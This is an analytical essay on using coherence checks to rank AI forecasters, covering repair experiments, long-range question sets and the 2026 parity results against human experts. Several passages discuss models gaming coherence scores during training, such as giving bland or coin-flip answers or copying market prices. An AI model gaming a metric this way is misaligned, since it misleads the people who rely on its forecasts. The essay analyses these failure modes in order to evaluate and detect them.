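Suppose an event A has a true chance of 10%. The model gives A a 15% chance but gives not-A 60%, perhaps because of the negative wording. The second answer implies a 40% chance of A, and the program averages this with the 15% in log-odds to get 25.5%.

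| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for A | 15% | 25.5% |
| Forecast for not-A | 60% | 74.5% |
| Expected squared error on A | 0.093 | 0.114 |
| Expected squared error on not-A | 0.180 | 0.114 |
| Expected total | 0.273 | 0.228 |

The expected total improves, but all of the improvement is in the forecast for not-A, which the program discards. The user who asked about A gets a worse forecast. If A happens, even the total squared error rises slightly, from 1.083 to 1.109, because the guarantee applies to the other score.

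Something similar probably happened to GPT-4o-mini. The Brier score of the average of two forecasts for one event equals the mean of their Brier scores minus a quarter of the mean squared gap between them. The NEGATION violation of 0.036 limits that last term to at most 0.009. The average scored 0.204 and the direct answers scored 0.185, so the answers implied by the negated questions must have scored between about 0.22 and 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. This estimate is rough because the program averages log-odds, not probabilities. The same calculation for PARAPHRASE gives about 0.17, so the paraphrases apparently drew slightly better answers than the original wordings.

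On this reading, the effect of a repair depends mostly on how good the second answer is. If the errors in the two answers are uncorrelated, their average beats the first answer only when the second answer's typical error is less than √3 (about 1.73) times the first's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 1.30.

Repairing NEGATION also worsened results on the five checks that contain a question of the form "A and B": ANDOR, AND, BUT, COND and CONDCOND. GPT-4o-mini may handle the negation of a compound question especially badly, but average violations are not enough to confirm this.

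### When coherence becomes a target

Paleka and colleagues warn that a model in training could exploit a coherence score, an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A forecaster that treats every event as an independent coin flip can pass all ten checks with a Brier score of 0.25, so a training signal that penalises only violations does not reward a model for being better informed than that.

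Training for coherence could make coherence scores worse at ranking forecasters by accuracy long before any forecaster became uninformative. Suppose coherence and Brier scores have a correlation of 0.62 among untrained forecasters, as the combined arbitrage score did on market questions. Developers then train their forecasters for coherence to different degrees, with no effect on accuracy. If this doubles the variance in coherence scores, the correlation falls to 0.62/√2, or 0.44. If it quadruples the variance, the correlation falls to 0.31.

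A coherence check can favour the worse of two methods even without any training. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measured a Qwen model's confidence in its answers to factual questions. One method asked the model to state its confidence. Another sampled 16 answers and used the share that agreed. Confidence in the answer to a two-step question should equal the product of the confidences in its steps. Stated confidence missed this by 0.060 on average and sampled confidence by 0.257. Stated confidence looked far more coherent only because it was nearly always close to 100%, and the product of two such values is also close to 100%. Sampled confidence was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, giving the right answer the higher confidence 82.5% of the time, against 55.9% for stated confidence and 50% for chance.

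A different check exposed the fault. Confidence in competing answers to one question should add up to 100%, but the stated confidences missed that total by about 500 percentage points on average. As in the repair experiment, a wider set of checks was harder to pass for the wrong reason, so a developer who trains on some checks should keep others for evaluation.

### The case for training and the case against

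In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes using the guaranteed profit from betting against a model as a penalty during training. The developer generates events whose logical relations are known, asks the model for their probabilities, calculates the profit and adds it to the training loss. The method doesn't require outcomes, so it would work for events decades away. The profit covers every implication of coherence for the events in the set, so if it is zero, the model cannot fail another coherence test on the same answers. This removes the loophole of training on NEGATION alone, but the model could still be incoherent on events outside the set. Andrews suggests using a second model to search for such events.

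A more general argument comes from Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on training language models for self-consistency. One of their formulas is

maximise (ordinary training objective) + λ × (consistency between answers)

where λ sets how much consistency counts. They argue that judging whether two answers agree is much easier than producing a correct answer, so a model can supply much of the training signal itself. They also hope that the habit will generalise, as training on some instructions teaches models to follow others.

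Both papers reject coherence as the only goal. Pres and colleagues warn that a model could learn bland answers that never contradict one another. They would keep the ordinary objective in the formula or limit how far the model drifts from its starting point, and they acknowledge that consistency may reduce a model's useful flexibility. Neither paper tests whether the training improves forecasts, and Matta and colleagues say that training directly against violations of this kind is unexplored.

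The main objection is that such training can spread a wrong answer to wordings where the model had been right. Suppose a model gives an event 80% in three wordings and 40% in a fourth, and the true chance is 40%. If a penalty on disagreement moves all four answers to their average of 70%, the summed squared error against the true chance falls from 0.48 to 0.36, which supports the training. But the one correct answer is now 30 points off, and users can no longer see from the disagreement that the forecast may be unreliable. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) cites a related result by Africa and Mani, who found that consistency training can reinforce misalignment that a model already has.

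### What training has done to accuracy

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* supplies accuracy figures for a method that trains partly on coherence. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with openly available weights, to revise another forecaster's answers. It sees a whole cluster of related questions at once, with the first forecaster's reasoning and estimates. Training minimises a roughly equal mix of three quantities:

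- the Brier score on the original questions
- the size of the logical violations
- the squared distance from the first forecaster's estimates

The related questions are synthetic and mostly have no recorded outcome, so they enter only the last two terms.

This training cut the Brier score by about 9% to 10%. Removing the first forecaster's inconsistencies without training had reduced it by less than a third as much. The rest of the improvement could come from the Brier term, which rewards accuracy directly, or from reading several pieces of reasoning about related events together. Only a comparison with the same training without the consistency penalty would show how much that penalty contributes.

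Training on outcomes alone also improves accuracy. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) rewarded models for good scores on resolved questions, using several proper scoring rules. Every trained version had a lower Brier score than the original model on 965 held-out questions.

Andrews cites a result in the opposite direction from the repair experiment. Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions, and its coherence violations on the benchmark by Paleka and colleagues fell, although the training did not target coherence. If this holds for other models, coherence looks more like a result of forecasting skill than a cause of it. Coherence scores should then stay informative about models trained on outcomes but become less informative about models trained on coherence.

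## Ranking forecasters on questions that resolve years from now

Someone who needs a forecast for 2035 cannot wait to see which forecaster was right before choosing one. Paleka and colleagues proposed coherence scores for this situation and built a set of long-range questions to accompany them. Ranking forecasters by these scores assumes that coherence remains linked to accuracy on questions that take years to resolve, and nobody has measured that link.

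### A question set for 2028

GPT-4o wrote the long-range questions from a prompt that gave 1 October 2024 as the current date and 1 January 2028 as the target. The prompt included the current date to keep the model from writing questions about events that had happened since its training data ended. The researchers kept 900 questions that passed their quality checks, including whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three years in a row and whether Switzerland will hold a national referendum on joining the European Union.

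They built 3,000 tuples from these questions, 300 for each of the ten checks. They ran one forecaster on them, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the chain-of-thought prompt. A tuple fails its check when its arbitrage score is 0.01 or higher.

| Check | Average arbitrage score | Tuples that fail | Average frequentist score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUT | 0.050 | 58% | 0.317 |
| CONDCOND | 0.044 | 65% | 0.296 |
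| COND | 0.042 | 66% | 0.242 |
| ANDOR | 0.034 | 46% | 0.190 |
| NEGATION | 0.033 | 49% | 0.178 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 0.031 | 35% | 0.186 |
| AND | 0.020 | 23% | 0.080 |
| OR | 0.016 | 36% | 0.105 |
| PARAPHRASE | 0.014 | 37% | 0.107 |
| CONSEQUENCE | 0.003 | 7% | 0.021 |
| All ten combined | 0.029 | – | 0.172 |

The combined score of 0.029 is better than the 0.042 of a forecaster that always answers 50%. It is also close to GPT-4o-mini's 0.030 on the 2024 news questions, but this similarity means little because the questions and prompts differ. These results cover only one forecaster, so they can't be used to rank forecasters.

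Paleka and colleagues call these scores the best proxy available for comparing long-range forecasting ability, but add that "many caveats apply". The main caveat is that nobody can test whether the scores predict accuracy until the questions resolve. Models can't memorise the answers, because they don't exist yet, so seeing the questions in training does not automatically make a model's score meaningless. A developer could still train a model to pass these particular checks, and the researchers suggest keeping some questions in future sets secret.

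The set is also becoming outdated, because Claude Opus 5's training data run to May 2026 and most of these questions resolve less than two years after that. Events may already have settled some of them. Paleka and colleagues describe the set as a prototype for a benchmark that would keep adding questions.

Researchers can run a real test after 1 January 2028 if they prepare for it. GPT-4o's forecasts are public, so anyone can score them then. Researchers can also still add other forecasters from 2024. An open-weight model that answers without a search engine has no more information today than it did in 2024, so the Llama 3.1 models could answer the questions now and their answers would still count as forecasts made more than three years ahead.

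Even then, 900 questions may be too few. Both published examples describe events that most informed people would call unlikely. Suppose the true chance is 2% and two forecasters say 1% and 5%. Their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.0008, and an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 1,500 independent questions. Questions about growth in different countries are not independent, since one recession can settle many of them.

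### Stock returns two, five and ten years ahead

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar also measured incoherence on outcomes years away. They asked GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's return on the first trading day after the second, fifth or tenth anniversary of the forecast date. They specified in the prompt that this meant one day's return, not the return over the whole period, and that the model should assume the company would still be listed.

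| Target day | Guaranteed profit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Next trading day | 0.0021 | 0.0015 to 0.0027 |
| 2 years ahead | 0.0080 | 0.0064 to 0.0099 |
| 5 years ahead | 0.0070 | 0.0056 to 0.0088 |
| 10 years ahead | 0.0077 | 0.0060 to 0.0096 |

Incoherence is three to four times higher for the distant days than for the next day, but it does not grow between two years and ten. One explanation is that the model can count past returns when it forecasts tomorrow but relies on looser judgment for a day in 2035. Another is that the longer prompt caused the increase, since irrelevant remarks alone raised the same model's incoherence up to tenfold. Adding the survival wording to the next-day question would help distinguish these explanations.

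These questions hardly test the ability to forecast ten years ahead. A stock's daily moves in 2035 will probably look much like its daily moves now, so a sensible forecaster gives nearly the same answer however far off the date is. Andrews and Sarkar present the exercise as showing that the measure works without outcomes, and they tested only one model on it.

### From a correlation to a ranking

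The formula applied earlier to the 2024 results, ½ + arcsin(r)/π, turns a correlation r into the chance that the more coherent of two forecasters is also the more accurate. To see why it holds when both scores are roughly normally distributed, let x be the difference between two forecasters' coherence scores, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The difference between their Brier scores, rescaled the same way, is then r × x + √(1 − r²) × e, where e is a random part unrelated to x. On a plane, the point (x, e) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The more coherent forecaster is the less accurate one when the two differences have opposite signs, which happens when the point falls in either of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r). Together the wedges cover arccos(r)/π of the circle, so the chance that the more coherent forecaster is the more accurate is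 1 − arccos(r)/π, which equals ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

| Correlation | Chance that the more coherent forecaster is more accurate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 56% |
| 0.49 (combined arbitrage score, news questions) | 66% |
| 0.60 | 70% |
| 0.85 (combined frequentist score, market questions) | 82% |
| 0.92 (COND, market questions) | 87% |

The interval for the correlation of 0.49 runs from −0.12 to 0.83, so the chance of a correct choice could be anywhere from 46% to 81%.

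Most wrong choices are between forecasters of nearly equal accuracy, so these mistakes matter little. Picking the most coherent of several forecasters improves on a random pick, on average, by r times as much as picking the most accurate one would, where r is the correlation between coherence and accuracy. For example, if Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of ten forecasters beats the average by about 0.031. With a correlation of 0.49, picking by coherence would gain about 0.015. That is a useful gain for a test that needs no outcomes, if the correlation measured on questions a few months away also holds for distant ones.

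### From months to years

All the questions in the 2024 test resolved within four months of one another, and the 2026 test used questions about the next day. Longer horizons could weaken the link between coherence and accuracy, partly because forecasters can know less about 2035 than about next month, so good forecasters stay closer to long-run averages and differ less from one another. In the Freeciv games, general capability also predicted accuracy less well at long range, although not at the most distant turn.

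However, fresher training data help far less on a question about 2035 than on one about next month, so differences in training cutoff should obscure the link between coherence and Brier accuracy less on long-range questions.

Evidence about people suggests that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to somewhat longer ranges. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* recounts a 2015 result by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. Those forecasts still looked less than a year ahead.

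The lead may not last over much longer periods. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, argues that people who practise on short-term questions may learn habits that fail on long-term ones. His example is the rule that things change more slowly than you think, which is good advice for forecasting the next month but may be bad for the next decade.

If an event has a 1% chance of happening in any given month, its chance of happening is about 3% within three months and about 70% within ten years. A forecaster that has learned that dramatic events rarely happen might answer 3% for three months and 10% for ten years. It would have an excellent record on short questions but be badly wrong on the long one. Its answers would still pass the CONSEQUENCE check, which only requires the ten-year probability to be at least as high as the three-month one.

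Language models have not been capable forecasters for long enough to settle this with live questions. The Metaculus Cup, which an AI first won in September 2026, covers four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an edge in forecasts spanning years, but according to the article, nobody has been able to test this rigorously.

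Researchers could test this sooner with models whose training text stops at a chosen year, such as those in *DatedGPT*. A model trained only on text up to 2015 could forecast events in 2020, and researchers could score its forecasts immediately. If they built enough of these models, they could compare coherence scores with accuracy five years ahead. The result might not apply to the leading commercial models, but it would be the first direct measurement of how coherence relates to accuracy over several years.

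### Forecasters close to the best humans

The 2024 correlations come from models that were clearly worse than expert forecasters, but the best systems of late 2026 are close to expert level. In Metaculus's FutureEval tournament series, AI bots and a team of ten expert forecasters (the Pros) answer the same questions. A score of 0 means the bots matched the Pros, and a negative score means they did worse.

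| Season | Score of the top bots against the Pros | Significant lead for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which gives a p-value of 0.935 for the difference between the teams, so the data are almost exactly what we would expect from equal teams. The best individual forecasters are still human, with Pros taking the top four places and six of the top ten. For the spring, Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gave an interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the bots' score on 297 scored questions. All of those questions resolved within five months, so the spring results show parity only at short range.

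The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. The institute warns that superforecasters last answered its questions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time.

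Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, disputes the finding. Its *Not So Fast* argues that many of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, are database lookups, unlike the novel problems the company's clients bring. The company also suspects that the systems copy market prices. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown and that none demonstrably beat it, so a system can rank high by staying near the price.

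If the leaders are close together in accuracy, coherence will rank them less reliably. Suppose a forecaster's coherence score reflects its accuracy plus some unrelated noise, and the noise stays the same while the spread in accuracy shrinks to a fraction k of what it was. The correlation r then falls to

k × r / √(1 − r² + k² × r²)

The percentages in the table are the chances that the more coherent of two forecasters is the more accurate.

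| Original correlation | Half the spread in accuracy | A quarter of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 (66%) | 0.27 (59%) | 0.14 (54%) |
| 0.62 (71%) | 0.37 (62%) | 0.19 (56%) |
| 0.85 (82%) | 0.63 (72%) | 0.37 (62%) |
| 0.92 (87%) | 0.76 (78%) | 0.51 (67%) |

Among leading forecasters, the spread in Brier scores could plausibly be a quarter of what it was in the 2024 test. Scores on market questions in that test covered a range of about 0.06, while the agents ranked second to fifth on FutureSearch's benchmark were within 0.004 of one another.

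The field as a whole is more spread out. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, far behind the team of the top ten. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot that Metaculus built from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a news search came 33rd of the 54 entrants who answered more than 75% of the questions in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. Coherence scores may still be good for identifying weak forecasters. They are much less helpful for choosing between the top three, but a wrong choice there also matters less, at least on questions that resolve soon. Forecasters that are about equally accurate at three months could differ widely in accuracy at ten years.

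The leading systems also work differently from the models of 2024. Cassi's system breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. Averaging several models reduces random variation, which makes answers more coherent whether or not the models have better information. An agent that stores its earlier forecasts could also make new ones consistent with them. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, observes that AI agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100% but still sometimes fail to apply probability correctly. If that is right, NEGATION and similar checks will soon give all the leading systems nearly the same score, and only harder checks will rank them.

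### Checks that depend on conditional forecasts

The COND check, the best predictor of accuracy in 2024, depends on conditional forecasts. On the 2028 questions, GPT-4o failed COND and CONDCOND more often than any other check. Checks with more questions per tuple are easier to fail, but COND still has the highest failure rate, 60%, after Paleka and colleagues adjust for tuple size.

GPT-4o might have failed the check because it gave "A and B" too high a probability, as a forecaster that hedges towards 50% would, rather than because its conditional forecast was wrong. The cause affects how far COND can be trusted as a guide to ordinary forecasts. If models fail because they misread conditional questions, the check mostly measures how well they read those questions, and a model that learned to read them properly would improve its score without forecasting ordinary events any better.

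Scoring the conditional forecasts themselves would help find the cause, but it is slow because many questions become void when their conditions aren't met. If each condition has a 20% chance, researchers need about 1,000 questions to get 200 scores, and many conditions about the distant future are less likely than that.

Conditional questions could still be the most useful ones for long horizons, because they can link a distant forecast to a series of nearer ones. For the event with a 1% chance each month, to which the forecaster gives 10% over ten years, researchers could ask for the chance that it happens in the first year, then for the chance in each later year if it has not happened before. If the forecaster correctly gives about 11% each time, its ten answers imply a chance of about 70% over the decade. That contradicts its direct answer of 10%, an inconsistency that CONSEQUENCE does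 not detect. The first question also resolves within a year, so its accuracy can be scored. However, a forecaster that gives 1% for every year would be coherent with its 10% and just as wrong.

### Track records and crowds

An AI forecaster can build a track record much faster than a person can. ForecastBench publishes a preliminary ranking once about 225 of a system's answers have resolved, which usually takes around ten days, and a full ranking after 50 days. Coherence scores therefore save a few weeks at most compared with waiting for this short-range record. For long-range questions, they are useful only if they predict accuracy better than the short-range record does, or improve the prediction when combined with it.

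If coherence is linked to long-range accuracy only through short-range skill, it will always predict long-range accuracy less well than short-range accuracy does. Suppose, for illustration, that short-range and long-range accuracy have a correlation of 0.6. Choosing between two forecasters by a long track record on short-range questions would then identify the better long-range forecaster about 70% of the time. A coherence score that has a correlation of 0.62 with short-range accuracy would have a correlation of 0.62 × 0.6 = 0.37 with long-range accuracy. Choosing by that score would identify the better forecaster 62% of the time.

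Coherence scores are more useful if they add information that a track record on short-range questions lacks. They might, because researchers can measure coherence on the long-range questions themselves. In the experiments on people, coherence on a topic mostly reflected knowledge of that topic, and a model that knows a lot about demography or energy may be coherent on questions about 2040 without being good at forecasting next week's news. But the added value may be small. If the track record and the coherence score each had a correlation of 0.6 with long-range accuracy and 0.62 with each other, using both would raise the correlation with accuracy to only 0.67, and the chance of picking the more accurate of two forecasters from 70% to 73%.

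A forecaster's track record is least useful on kinds of question that have no recent precedent. Paleka and colleagues give the example of questions about pandemics before 2020, for which there were no suitable past results. Coherence checks work as well on such questions as on any others, so they probably add the most here.

Intersubjective scoring can also be used before a question resolves. It measures how far each forecast is from the average forecast of a group with a strong record. This works well if the group is much closer to the truth than the forecasters being scored. If the true chance of an event is 30% and the group's average is 40%, a forecaster who says 40% scores better than one who says 30%.

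| Forecast | Squared distance from the truth | Squared distance from the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Scoring forecasters against the crowd's forecast can give a perfect forecaster the same score as one that says 50%, and a forecaster that copies the crowd beats both. When AI forecasters were far behind the best humans, the crowd's errors were small compared with theirs. Now that the best AI forecasters are roughly level with superforecasters, the crowd's errors may be larger than the differences between them, so this method may no longer show which is best.

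Forecasters can copy the market price on any question that has a public one, which is a problem for both track records and intersubjective scores. Coherence checks could help detect this. A market may price A and B separately but rarely prices "A and B" or "B given A", so a forecaster that copies prices has to work out those probabilities itself. If it scores well on the priced questions but its forecasts for the combined ones are inconsistent with them, its good scores probably come more from the market than from its own forecasting.
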